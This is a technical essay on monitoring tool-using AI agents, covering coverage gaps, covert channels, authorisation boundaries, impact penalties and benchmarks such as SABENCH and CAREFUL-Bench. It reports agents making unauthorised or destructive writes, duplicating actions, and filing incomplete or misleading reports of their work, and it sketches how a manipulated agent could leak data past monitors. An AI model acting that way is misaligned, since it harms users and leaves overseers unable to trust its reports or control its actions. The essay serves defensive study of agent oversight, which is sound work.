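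Saltzer and Schroeder gave the second requirement its usual name, complete mediation, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975): "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They applied it to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well, and said the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. They were also wary of saving the result of a check and reusing it later. For example, suppose the developer approves the test command once and the harness stores the approval. If the agent then edits the test script, the same approved command does something the developer never considered.

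Saltzer and Schroeder called security a negative requirement because it aims to prevent all unauthorised use. Proving that a system meets this requirement means showing that every possible threat was anticipated. Anderson similarly noted that when a team hired to break into a system fails, the system's security remains unknown. Statistical tests can estimate how often a monitor misses the kinds of effect tested, but clean runs alone cannot establish that it misses nothing.

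### Programs that the agent calls

A reference monitor controls which data a program can use. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how to stop a program from passing on data it is allowed to use. He pointed out that a leak usually leaves no sign, unlike a malfunction, which shows up in the program's wrong results.

The simplest solution is total isolation, which bars the confined program from calling any other program. Lampson rejected this as impractical because even ordinary requests to the operating system count as calls. He replaced it with a rule he named transitivity, under which whoever confines a program must also confine every program it calls, unless they trust the called program not to leak.

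The developer therefore has to confine or trust everything the invoice agent calls, or else prevent the call. The package's installation scripts need the same restrictions as the agent, and so does the nightly test, even though the computer's scheduler starts it after the agent has finished. The developer cannot confine a remote cloud service, so they must either trust it with whatever the agent sends or withhold the token.

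Lampson also required that a confined program keep no information from one call to the next. The agent's note for later sessions breaks this rule. If the note contains a customer's name, a session a week later could send the name in an email without ever opening the customer records.

Lampson's list of possible leaks includes files and messages, but also less obvious routes. A program could encode data in the bill for its services, or in how heavily it loads the machine, which another program can measure. Lampson wrote that a trustworthy operating system has to list every such channel and block each one, but he doubted that any rigorous method could find them all in a system of even moderate complexity. An easier alternative is for the operating system to limit how much information a hidden channel can carry.

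In practice, coverage can only be complete relative to a stated list of channels. A list meant to catch honest errors and overreach can omit the most obscure channels, because an agent that merely errs or overreaches has no reason to encode customer records in the processor's workload, though a manipulated agent might have one.

### Limits on what a monitor can enforce

Even a monitor that sees every step cannot enforce every rule. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied monitors that watch a program run and stop it just before it breaks a rule. Such a monitor has no information about future steps or other ways the run could have gone.

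Let σ be one run of the program, Π the set of all its possible runs, and P the policy. The monitor needs a test p that it can apply to each run separately:

P(Π) holds exactly when p(σ) is true for every σ in Π

Every violation must also become final after finitely many steps. If p(σ) is false, there must be some step i after which p stays false however the run continues. Policies that meet these conditions are called safety properties, and Schneider proved that a monitor of this kind cannot enforce any other policy exactly.

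One of Schneider's examples is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor starts in a "no file read" state and switches to "file read" when the program reads a file. From then on, it stops the program at any attempt to send. The same design could stop the invoice agent from using the network once it has read the customer records. It would also block harmless traffic, including the next prompt to the model, unless the developer made an exception.

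A more precise rule would be that nothing the agent sends may depend on the customer records. No such monitor can enforce exactly this rule. If the agent sends the message "test passed", whether that reveals anything about the records depends on what the agent would have sent if they had been different, and a single run does not contain that information. The monitor therefore has to enforce something stricter, such as a ban on all sending.

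The developer might also want the agent to shut down the test database eventually. A monitor can never detect a violation of this rule, because the agent might still comply later. But the monitor can enforce a rule that no database runs for more than an hour, if it can stop the database itself.

Schneider's result assumes that the monitor receives every relevant step, that the program cannot interfere with the monitor, and that the monitor can stop the program. For the rule about messages, somebody must first identify every way of sending one, "some obvious and others buried deep within the bowels of the target". The theorem therefore applies only once the coverage problem is solved. Basin, Jugé and colleagues relaxed the assumption that the monitor can stop the program in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.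 For example, if someone uses a stolen token on another machine, the developer may be able to see this in the cloud service's log, but a monitor on the developer's computer cannot stop it.

### The gap between reach and observation

Let R be the set of every effect the agent could cause, and O the set of every effect that the monitors reliably observe. The gap is whatever is in R but not in O:

U = R − O

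Coverage is complete only if U is empty. R depends on what the agent could do with its access, so it is larger than the footprint of any one run. A log of all eight steps of the invoice run does not show that U is empty, because the token might also have let the agent delete the records. O excludes effects that a monitor learns of only from the agent's own account, and effects recorded in a log that the agent can edit.

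With several monitors, O is the union of what each one observes, so another monitor narrows the gap only if it observes something the others don't. Toyoda and colleagues identified 15 routes by which an agent can act and compared them with six arrangements of controls outside the kernel. Five routes passed through none of the controls, so no combination of those six arrangements would check them. The five include background processes that outlast the call that started them and jobs handed to a scheduler. The invoice agent's database and nightly test use these two routes. Toyoda and colleagues derived most of this by analysing the designs, and their experiments tested only one of the five routes.

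A percentage is a poor measure of the size of U, because it depends on how one divides up the effects. By the same analysis, a control in the kernel could check 13 of the 15 routes unconditionally. In the experiment, ActPlane checked 7 of the 15 actions, mainly because it had no way to check seven others, which were calls to tool servers. A percentage also doesn't show whether the missing effect involves a temporary file or the customer database.

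### Drawing up the list of possible effects

The inventory starts with the tools the harness provides. One then adds everything those tools can start, open, log in to or change, and repeats this for each new entry. If Aₙ is the list after n rounds,

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ ∪ reach(Aₙ)

The process ends when a round adds nothing new. R then contains every effect, including reading, that anything on the final list can have. The list stays finite because its entries are kinds of resource rather than individual files.

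Saltzer and Schroeder described a similar chain of checks to determine whether a user, O'Hara, could ever open a certain file: whether O'Hara has access, whether O'Hara can change who has access, whether O'Hara can change who may make that change, and so on. An agent's inventory must therefore include permission settings and the monitor's own configuration.

Suppose the invoice agent's harness provides a file editor and a shell, both running under the developer's account. The cloud token would let the agent change customer records and start the job that deploys new code to the live billing service.

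| Round | New entries | How the agent reaches them | Effects to add to R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | File editor and shell | The harness provides them | Reading or changing the developer's files, starting programs |
| 1 | Package manager, database program, scheduler, cloud token, notes file, harness settings | Through the shell and the editor | Changing packages for other projects, leaving processes running, altering permissions |
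| 2 | Installation scripts, cloud account, scheduled jobs, later sessions | Through the package manager, token, scheduler and notes | Running other people's code, copying or deleting customer records, acting after the session |
| 3 | Deployment job, email tool available in later sessions | Through the cloud account and the notes | Changing the live billing service, sending messages |
| 4 | Credentials that the deployment job holds | Through the deployment job | Changing the servers and databases those credentials open |
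| 5 | None, if those systems lead nowhere new | | |

The agent in the example never deleted a record or touched the live service, but both effects belong in R. Some entries cannot be examined, such as the installation scripts of a package the agent has not chosen yet. It is safest to give these the broadest possible effect, which here is anything the developer's account can do. This may waste some effort, but omitting an effect leaves a gap that nobody knows about.

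A general checklist helps catch missing categories. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) lists nine kinds of resources that agents may affect, including files, processes, credentials, cloud services, code repositories, agent memory and physical devices.

The shell accounts for much of the table. *Reachability, Not Observation* (Takashita, 2026) inventories one coding agent from the inside. Only 30% of the agent's tools were visible at the start of a session, though it could load the others later. The visible tools could already produce all 10 kinds of effect in the inventory because one of them was a shell. With every tool named for a particular effect removed, the agent could still produce 5 of the 10 through the shell. Someone who reads only the names of an agent's tools will therefore underestimate R.

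The inventory also goes out of date. Whenever the agent gets a new tool or credential, or someone expands what an existing one can do, the rounds have to start again from that entry.

### Finding effects that tool descriptions omit

Many tools come from outside developers, who distribute them through programs called tool servers. These servers offer tools to agents using a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The model chooses among the tools by reading their descriptions, which can be wrong. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) defines a tool's undeclared side effects as the effects it has that its description doesn't claim. They include heavy use of computing resources, lasting changes to the system, and data leaks. For example, a tool described as searching local files might also upload each search query to a remote server.

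In *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026) look for such effects in the tool's code. Their main example is a tool described as writing content to a file. Its code also sends the tool's name and the size of the content to a metrics service. Even this metadata may disclose too much on a confidential project.

Their analyser examines the code without running it and considers every path the program could take. It relies on labels for the library functions that act on the outside world, such as those that write files or open network connections. It traces data from the tool's inputs through the code to find which of these functions the tool can reach. It uses library functions because the operating system's basic write operation is too general, since the same operation can write to a file, send data over a network or pass it to another program. If a tool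 uses basic operations directly, the analyser should either reject it or assume a broad effect.

The output is a short summary called a synopsis. For the file-writing tool, it has three lines:

- path → writes to the file system
- content → writes to the file system
- content → writes to the network

The network entry is missing from the tool's description, and someone compiling R can copy it straight from the synopsis.

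The analyser cannot determine which file the tool will write, because the path arrives only when the agent calls the tool. Assuming that it could be any file is right for an inventory, but too strict for deciding whether to allow a call. The prototype therefore also requires tool developers to wrap each effect in a small sandbox that compares the actual path or network address with the user's policy. A second analysis confirms that the developer has wrapped every effect and that no code alters the sandbox's settings. A full system would also need proof that the server is running the code that the analyser examined.

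Adam and colleagues replayed three sessions, each in an acceptable and a harmful version. Code analysis alone blocked all three harmful versions but also one acceptable version, because it could not tell which files the agent would write. With the sandboxes added, the prototype gave the right result in all six cases. A single sandbox around the whole server, with one fixed policy, gave the right result in three. The developers chose the cases themselves, and six are too few to estimate an error rate.

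The prototype analyses tools written in Rust, whose strict rules make effects easier to trace than in Python or JavaScript. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) tested another analyser on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. Without running the code, the analyser flagged both Python servers but none of the seven JavaScript ones. When it ran the servers in a sandbox, it flagged all nine. However, running a tool reveals only the effects that occur in that run, so an inventory benefits from both methods.

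Code analysis also does not cover what happens outside the code, which Adam and colleagues note includes shell commands, databases and web services. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) presents a different analyser for tool servers and notes that it may miss code that a tool generates while running. The analyser also leaves out chains of tools on different servers, which can pass data to each other through files, web requests, prompts or credentials.

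Such chains can cause harm even if every tool's description is accurate. In one of the replayed sessions, the agent copied a settings file containing a secret key into a project and later published the project online. Both operations are ordinary, so the leak appears in the inventory only if the inventory's author follows the copied file from one tool to the next.

### Watching a channel or removing it

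Because U = R − O, the developer can close a gap either by monitoring a channel, which adds it to O, or by removing the channel, which takes it out of R.

Watching works best when the task needs the channel and the damage can be repaired. Saltzer and Schroeder compare this approach to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can still get in, but the damaged cabinet shows the owner that someone has read the files, and the owner can then replace a stolen plan. In the invoice case, a record of the old package version lets the developer restore it. If the record shows that the agent read the token, the developer can cancel it. But the developer cannot use a record to recover customer data that has left the company. Saltzer and Schroeder also warn that a clever computer intruder can erase the evidence, so the record has to be kept where the agent cannot change it.

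The best case for removal is a system in which the agent can act almost only through a few checked tools. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes such a design. The agent runs in an isolated environment called the Airlock and connects to the outside world only through tools that the parties have agreed on. Each tool call must come with a mathematical proof that it keeps to the contract, and the Airlock checks the proof before carrying out the call.

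In one example, a travel agency's agent books a trip for a family and applies for a visa. Its five tools rate hotels, book them, download mail, send the passport and claim payment. The contract limits spending to 2,000 euros and allows only the consulate to receive the passport. The passport stays in the Airlock, so the agent never has a copy to send by other means. If the agent follows a malicious email and tries to send the passport to a different address, the call fails because there is no valid proof that it complies with the contract, whether or not the email is detected as an attack.

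Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's conditions hold for any agent, even a hostile one. The proof assumes that the isolation works, and the guarantee extends to the real world only if the tool descriptions are accurate. Somebody also has to write the contract in a formal language, which is practical for bookings and payments but much harder for open-ended programming, where the agent usually needs a shell.

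Removal has to block the effect, not just the tool named after it, as Takashita's result for the shell shows. A rule that denies all network traffic except to approved addresses does this because it applies to any program that tries to connect. When Toyoda and colleagues added such a rule, it stopped both direct network actions in their test, as the kernel sensor confirmed.

The developer of the invoice agent could combine the two approaches by running the agent in a disposable copy of the project, with no cloud token and with network access only to the package registry and the model's server. This removes the cloud account, and everything the agent could reach through it, from the inventory. Installing a package then affects only the copy, and deleting the copy also deletes the database, the note and the nightly job. The agent can no longer test its code on real invoices, so the developer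 might supply invented ones. The code edits and the two network connections still need monitoring, since either connection could carry data out. But the agent never receives the customer records, so nobody has to check whether messages on those connections contain any.

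## Deciding which tool calls were authorised

A monitor that records every effect still needs a standard for deciding which ones the user permitted. In a complete log of the invoice run, the edit to the billing code and the download of customer records both appear as successful operations, so the log alone provides no basis for treating them differently.

Researchers have developed two kinds of standard. An authorisation boundary is the set of effects the user has permitted for a given task, and any other effect is a violation. An impact penalty measures how far an action moves the environment from a baseline, such as the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. A penalty needs no list of permissions, but by itself it cannot distinguish a large change the user wanted from an equally large one they did not.

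### Collateral damage in SABENCH

SABENCH, the office benchmark from *Task Success Is Not Enough*, measures violations of an authorisation boundary. Each of its 201 tasks has goal conditions, a starting state and a set of writes the user has authorised. A write is any operation that changes something. SABENCH describes each write by its tool, its action, the object and fields it changes, and whether anyone outside the workspace can see the result.

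After a run, a program collects the writes that succeeded and removes the permitted ones. With τ for the sequence of tool calls and W(τ) for its writes, the collateral damage is

CD(τ) = set(W(τ)) − (A_explicit ∪ A_implicit)

A_explicit contains the writes the user authorised, and A_implicit contains the bookkeeping that accompanies them. A_implicit is very small. An agent may mark an email as read if it also does something else with that email, such as replying to it or archiving it, but every calendar or ticket write needs explicit authorisation.

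Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel the 12 May meeting in a weekly series, and the agent cancels that meeting and then the whole series:

W(τ) = {cancel the 12 May meeting, cancel the series}

A_explicit = {cancel the 12 May meeting}, A_implicit = ∅

CD(τ) = {cancel the series}

The 12 May meeting is cancelled, so the run reaches its goal, but it also contains one unauthorised write. If the agent noticed and recreated the series, the calendar might look right at the end. The formula would still count the cancellation of the series, because it covers the writes themselves and not just the final state. That is sensible here, since the attendees may already have received a cancellation notice.

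### The traps and the results

Each SABENCH task sets one of four traps.

| Trap | Example request | Complication | Unauthorised write | Share of runs with unauthorised writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email | Alice sent two emails with that subject | Forwarding one of them without asking | 38.8% |
| Mis-targeting | Reply to the latest packet request | There is an older request and a look-alike from another sender | Replying to the wrong email | 7.8% |
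| Cascade harm | Move the 22 April review to 11am | The event includes external partners | Sending them invitations nobody asked for | 6.5% |
| Overreach | Reply to a customer's email about an outage | An internal ticket covers the same outage | Commenting on the ticket as well | 11.0% |

The benchmark combines each trap with four arrangements of the starting state, in which the target stands alone, belongs to a series or thread, is reachable by outsiders, or has related records in another tool. Agents made unauthorised writes in 9.4% of runs when the target stood alone and 11.0% when it was reachable by outsiders. The rate was about twice as high when the target belonged to a series or thread (22.1%) or had related records in another tool (21.0%).

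Eleven models attempted every task once, giving 2,211 runs, and 15.2% of the runs contained at least one unauthorised write. The rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. A model's success rate was a poor predictor of unauthorised writes. DeepSeek V3.2 reached the goal in 87.6% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 88.1%, but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorised writes in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%.

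Among the runs that reached their goal, 252 (12.8%) contained unauthorised writes, and 192 of these were on ambiguous tasks. The right first step on an ambiguous task is to ask, so A_explicit is empty and the task has no goal conditions. Every run on such a task therefore counts as reaching its goal, even if the agent guessed. On unambiguous tasks, 60 of the 1,477 runs that reached their goal (4.1%) contained unauthorised writes, which is a better estimate of how often an agent does what it was asked and something extra.

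The 38.8% on ambiguous tasks is high given that the models were told to ask a question when a request was ambiguous. When the ambiguous target belonged to a series or thread, they guessed in 76.1% of runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the fewest unauthorised writes but asked needless questions most often, on 17.3% of unambiguous tasks.

SABENCH ignores reads, and it measures non-compliance rather than harm. A stray comment on an internal ticket and an email to the wrong customer both count as violations, though a separate label records which violations outsiders could see. Counting only those would halve the overall rate to 7.6%. Developers have since released successors to the leading models tested, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, so the rates do not describe current agents.

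SABENCH's boundary between authorised and unauthorised writes appears reasonable but strict. Three people who did not know the benchmark's verdicts judged 106 possible writes. A majority gave a definite answer on 78 of them, and that answer matched the benchmark's in 72 cases. In the other six, the majority would have allowed a write that the benchmark forbids.

### When a permitted action happens twice

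SABENCH's formula counts distinct writes, so it cannot detect when an authorised write happens twice. If the user wanted one reply and the agent sent the same reply twice, the formula counts only one write, which was permitted.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, studied how such duplicates arise. For example, when an agent asks a service to charge a customer and the request times out, the charge may have failed, or it may have gone through and only the confirmation was lost. Retrying could charge the customer twice, but giving up could leave them uncharged. Li tested nine models in 25,930 runs on simulated billing, email, deployment and similar services, introduced faults, and counted the actions each service carried out.

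When only the confirmation was lost, the six strongest models almost always checked before trying again, and they duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs. The duplication rate rose to 56% when the original request was delayed. The agent checked, found nothing, and sent the request again, and then both requests took effect. Waiting before trying again is safe only if the agent knows how long a request can be delayed. In all 123 runs where an agent waited at least a minute, it still duplicated the action.

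A duplicate can occur when the agent makes only one call. In some runs the network delivered one request twice and reported success, and the strongest models had a duplicate in 74% of these. A monitor that checks only tool calls would record one permitted call. Authorisation should therefore set a limit on the effect, such as one charge to this customer, and the monitor should count charges in the service's own records. The agent's report is a poor substitute for those records, since agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs that contained a duplicate.

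Services can prevent most of these duplicates with an idempotency key, a label that the agent attaches to a request. The service carries out only one request with each key, however many copies arrive. When Li made keys available for every write that needed one, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first attempt or changed it when they retried.

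### Using a reference solution as the boundary

*CAREFUL-Bench* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) compares tool calls with existing reference solutions, so it doesn't need a separate set of permissions for each task. It uses the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark that includes multi-step conversations with simulated services and provides a reference solution for each request. The leaderboard's checker ignores extra calls as long as the model reaches the right state and obtains the required results. CAREFUL-Bench re-examines the same runs and counts every destructive call beyond the reference solution. It also counts repeated writes.

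To decide which calls were destructive, Kovalenko and Redchych ran all 128 functions in the simulators and compared the state before and after. Forty-nine functions changed something. Two people and two language models then labelled which of these delete or overwrite data, reach other people, move money or act in the physical world. A function counted as destructive if any of the four labelled it that way, which gave 24. The labels differed even for overwriting a file, which both models labelled destructive and both people did not.

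The stricter scoring changed which model had the higher success rate. On the 200 basic conversations, the open model Llama-xLAM-2-8B succeeded in 77.0% under the official rules and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 71.5%. The stricter rules, which fail any conversation with an unrequested destructive call or a repeated write, lowered these rates to 62.5% and 69.0%. Unrequested calls were especially common when the function a task needed was missing and the model used a destructive one instead.

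These counts are more useful for comparing models than as absolute rates. Claude Haiku 5.5 had 70 unrequested destructive calls according to one judge's labels and 201 according to the final labels, but the ranking of models hardly changed. A reference solution is also only one way of doing a task, so an agent that deletes a file and writes a corrected version may be within what the user wanted, even if the reference solution edits the file in place.

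The benchmark also tested whether models ask for permission. Kovalenko and Redchych added a scripted user who answers questions, which the original benchmark lacks. This raised Haiku's average score by 4.4 points, mostly because it could now get answers to clarifying questions. Models rarely asked for permission. Of the 712 conversations that called for a destructive action, no model completed more than six with the user's confirmation for every such action. This suggests that a boundary will often fail if it depends on the model to ask, although skipping confirmation is not always wrong, since the user had asked for these actions.

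Simple remedies did little to change this. Labelling each function as read-only or destructive made no measurable difference to any of the eight models given the labels. In an earlier paper by the same researchers, *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), none of the trained versions learned to ask which contact the user meant when given ambiguous tasks they had not seen in training.

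### Measuring distance from a baseline

Research on impact penalties began with agents in small simulated worlds, where nobody had written down what the agent was allowed to change. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the general form. At each step the agent receives

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

where r is the reward for the task, s′ is the baseline state, d measures how far the actual state is from it, and β sets the weight of the penalty. An agent told to make an omelette should still break eggs, because the reward for the omelette exceeds the penalty. It should walk around a vase if breaking it would save only a few seconds.

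The choice of baseline for a side-effect penalty can create bad incentives. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* noted that penalising an agent for any difference from the starting state makes it resist other people's changes. Comparing against what would have happened without the agent avoids this, but Krakovna and colleagues describe how it can lead an agent to undo its own work. An agent rewarded for saving a vase from falling off a conveyor belt may collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken without the agent and keeping it intact is penalised as a side effect.

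A third baseline compares each action with doing nothing for that one step. This removes both incentives but can miss delayed effects. Putting a vase on the belt does no immediate damage, and by the time the vase breaks, its fall is already part of the baseline. The invoice agent's nightly job is similarly delayed, since scheduling it changes one line in a file and the test runs hours later. Krakovna and colleagues address this by simulating the future after the action and the future after doing nothing, with the agent idle from then on in both, and comparing the two.

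They measure distance by relative reachability, the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here S is the set of all states, and R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. In the simplest version, R is 1 if x is reachable and 0 if it is not. An action that cuts off 20 of 100 reachable states has a distance of 0.2. The exact calculation covers every pair of states, so it is only practical in tiny worlds. A disk with 300 bits has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states.

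Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced reachable states with auxiliary goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, penalises an action for changing how well the agent could pursue each of these other goals:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Qᵢ(s, a) is the reward the agent could collect under auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then acted as well as possible. ∅ means doing nothing. The goals can be chosen at random. In one small grid world, five random goals were enough to stop the agent from pushing a crate into a corner it couldn't be moved out of, probably because such damage interferes with many goals at once.

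The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses. This matters in the invoice case because reading the cloud token gives the agent new abilities without taking any away. Relative reachability, as defined above, would not penalise reading the token. Attainable utility preservation would, but only if some auxiliary goal depended on access to the cloud account.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested the method in SafeLife, a game with billions of states. With the default settings, the agent earned 98% of an unpenalised agent's reward and caused just over half the side effects. The benefit varied by task, and in one task the method removed only about a quarter of the side effects. With a large enough penalty, the agent stopped moving.

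A side-effect penalty covers only effects that its state description or auxiliary goals can represent. If the state description includes only the developer's disk, sending customer records to an outside address does not change that description, so the penalty is zero. Krakovna and colleagues add that if doing nothing would crash a car, a penalty measured against inaction does not count coffee spilled inside the car.

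### Penalties for language-model agents

More recent work adapts these ideas to language models, for which nobody can calculate the Q-values. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, use scores from several overseers, which can be smaller language models. With qᵢ for the score from overseer i and a₀ for a cautious baseline action, the penalty is

Δ(s, a) = Σᵢ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

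The system picks the action with the highest value of U(s, a) − λΔ(s, a), where U is the main agent's own estimate of how useful the action is.

Suppose the invoice agent can install a package machine-wide (usefulness 0.9), install it for this project only (0.8), or do nothing (0). Two overseers rate scope and reversibility, and both give doing nothing a score of 1. They give the project-only installation 0.9 each, so Δ is 0.2. They give the machine-wide installation 0.4 and 0.7, so Δ is 0.9. With no penalty, the agent installs the package machine-wide. At λ = 0.5, the machine-wide installation is worth 0.45 and the project-only one 0.7, so the agent chooses the project-only one. Above λ = 4, it does nothing.

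The system adjusts λ as it runs:

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α)

In the simplest case, ℓₜ is 1 if the last action was a violation and 0 otherwise, α is the violation rate the designer will tolerate, and η sets the size of each adjustment. With η = 0.1 and α = 0.05, a violation raises λ by 0.095 and each clean step lowers it by 0.005. One violation and 19 clean steps therefore cancel out, which is a violation rate of 5%. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run violation rate will not exceed α if the baseline action is harmless and a large enough λ always leads the agent to choose it.

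They tested this on text adventure games in which actions can be deceptive or harmful. In one game, an unconstrained agent had a violation rate of 21.5% and earned an average reward of 54.0. With a 15% target, the rate fell to 12.7% and the reward stayed about the same, at 55.5. With a 5% target, the rate was 6.2% and the reward fell to 39.5. In a coding test, the method also kept violations close to the target, but the agent solved fewer tasks.

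This standard still depends on an authorisation boundary, because someone has to decide which actions count as violations before the system can adjust λ. The overseers also have to notice the problem, because a harmful action that they score the same as the baseline receives zero penalty. As Overman and Bayati acknowledge, a long-run rate suits frequent, minor violations better than rare disasters. For example, a developer could tolerate an occasional stray file but would not accept a 5% rate of leaking customer records.

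*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives a theoretical version for agents that cannot observe their whole environment. It averages each auxiliary goal over the states the agent considers possible and penalises any change in that average. Low impact ranks above the task but below deferring to people, keeping the off switch working and telling the truth. Because the penalty depends on the agent's beliefs, it misses any effect the agent does not foresee.

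Fei, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *StateForge*, train tool-using models with a penalty measured from the task's intended outcome. For each task they record the changes that a correct solution makes, and then score the model's run by

R_goal = (required changes made correctly) / (required changes + U)

where U measures the size of any unexpected changes. A model that makes both of two required changes scores 1. If it also deletes an unrelated record with eight fields, U is 8 and the score falls to 2/10. This penalty distinguishes wanted from unwanted changes because it contains a boundary, namely the list of required changes. It covers only the declared state at the end of a run, so a model that deletes a record and restores it exactly loses nothing.

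### Writing a boundary for the invoice task

The developer in the invoice example can write a workable boundary in five steps.

1. Write down the changes the request names. Here the agent may edit the invoice code. It may not edit the test, or it could make the test pass without fixing anything.
2. Add the changes that have to follow. Fei and colleagues check this in both directions: the target must include every requested change, and every change in the target must be requested or follow necessarily from the request. If the test needs a database, starting one passes this check, but leaving it running does not.
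3. Go through the inventory of everything the agent could affect, and mark each kind of effect as permitted, forbidden or requiring a question. Include reads and network connections. Any effect that is missing from the inventory requires a question.
4. Set limits on place, number and time, such as one database, on this machine, until the session ends.
5. Ask a colleague to judge a few real or invented runs without seeing the draft. Where the colleague disagrees with it, reword the rule or have the agent ask.

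For the eight things the agent did, the result might look like this:

| What the agent did | Verdict | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Edited the invoice code | Permitted | The request names it |
| Installed a package for every project | Ask first | The agent may install packages only inside this project |
| Started a database and left it running | Start permitted, leaving it running forbidden | The agent must stop what it starts |
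| Read the cloud token | Forbidden | The test runs without cloud access |
| Downloaded customer records | Forbidden | The agent may use invented invoices |
| Left the records in a temporary folder | Forbidden | The agent may keep only temporary files that the test produces, and must delete them at the end |
| Wrote a note for later sessions | Ask first | It affects work outside this task |
| Scheduled the test every night | Ask first | It continues after the task |

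A different developer might allow the note or the nightly test without a question. The table records one developer's permissions, and it is useful because a monitor can compare a run with them.

The agent must ask in four situations even if it is confident about what the user wants:

- The request fits more than one object, as with two emails that have the same subject.
- The next step would delete data, reach other people, spend money or outlast the session, and the request does not mention it.
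- A tool or permission that the task needs is missing, and the agent is about to use a substitute.
- An earlier action may or may not have taken effect, and the agent has no reliable way to check.

Li's results give some support to the last rule. When a service offered no way to check whether an action had taken effect, the strongest models usually asked a human operator, and they produced duplicates in 13% of runs. When they could check only against records that might be out of date, they produced duplicates in 31% of runs.

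A request for permission should name the exact effect, and approval should add only that effect to the permitted set. If the developer agrees to a download of ten anonymised invoices, that does not permit the agent to download the customer table. The harness should hold the action until it gets an answer, and it should apply these rules itself because models rarely ask for permission unprompted.

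### The objection that nobody can list every permitted effect

One objection is that the developer cannot foresee everything a legitimate run will do. Installing a package may create hundreds of files with unpredictable names, and an unusual bug may need a fix in a part of the code the developer did not expect. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* raised the same difficulty with trying to list every harm.

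If a developer forgets to include something harmful in a list of prohibitions, the agent can do it without anyone noticing. With a list of permissions, an omission means the agent has to ask before doing something useful. The developer also doesn't need to name every permitted effect, since a rule such as "any file inside the project's package folder" covers hundreds of files.

Telling agents to ask before acting leads to extra questions and unfinished work. *Task Success Is Not Enough* tested an instruction to ask before any write that outsiders could see or that changed something the user had not named. On 115 of the riskier tasks, this reduced the share of runs with unauthorised writes by 52% to 71% for three models, but the share that reached the goal fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. Part of this drop is probably because SABENCH has no user to answer the questions. Asking the models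 to list their intended writes first lowered the share that reached the goal by at most seven points, but it clearly reduced unauthorised writes for only one of the three.

People will still disagree about whether some effects were authorised, however carefully the developer writes the rules. In the human check of SABENCH, 28 of the 106 writes had no majority for either answer. A monitor can record such cases as undecided and pass them to the user, instead of counting them as violations. If the agent is about to do several things the boundary does not mention, an impact penalty could rank them so that the user reviews those furthest from the baseline first. A low score would not show that an effect was permitted.

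The objection is stronger for coding than for office work. SABENCH can describe a write with a handful of fields because calendars and ticket systems offer only a few operations. An equivalent for coding agents would need rules for folders and files, a way to extract every change from the code, and a check of what the changes do. *Task Success Is Not Enough* leaves this to future work. A developer can already write the invoice boundary, but SABENCH's published violation rates don't show how often a coding agent would cross it.

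## Choosing where to observe the agent

To compare a run with its authorisation boundary, a developer needs a record of what the agent did. This record can come from five sources: the agent's own report, the harness's log of tool calls, the operating system's record of each program's system calls, the network traffic, and the logs of the outside services the agent used. Records made close to the model tend to contain more of the agent's reasons, but those made further away are usually harder for the agent to change.

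### The agent's own report

The report costs nothing extra, because the agent normally writes one when it finishes. It leaves out most of the work, however. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared the final reports from 5,115 real coding sessions with the logs of tool calls. They measured

omission = 1 − (logged actions that some claim in the report refers to) / (all logged actions)

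On average, an agent's report mentioned about one in eleven of its actions. This overstates the gap somewhat, because the method matches each claim to at most one action, so "I ran the tests" counts once even if the agent ran them ten times. But when a language model tried to reconstruct the log from the report alone, it recovered only a fifth of the types of action. Reports were about equally incomplete whether or not a person later had to correct the agent's work, so a thin report doesn't indicate that something went wrong.

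Agents' reports can also be false. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a complete review or did not disclose the unread files. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classified failures that users described and found that an agent misstated what it had done in 10.3% of the accounts.

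The agent writes the report, so anything that misleads the agent can also distort the report. A developer can still use the report as a list of claims to check against other records.

### The harness's log of tool calls

The harness carries out every tool call, so it can record each one with its arguments and result with little overhead. The log includes actions that the agent leaves out of its report. In the invoice case, the log would contain the exact command that installed the package for every project.

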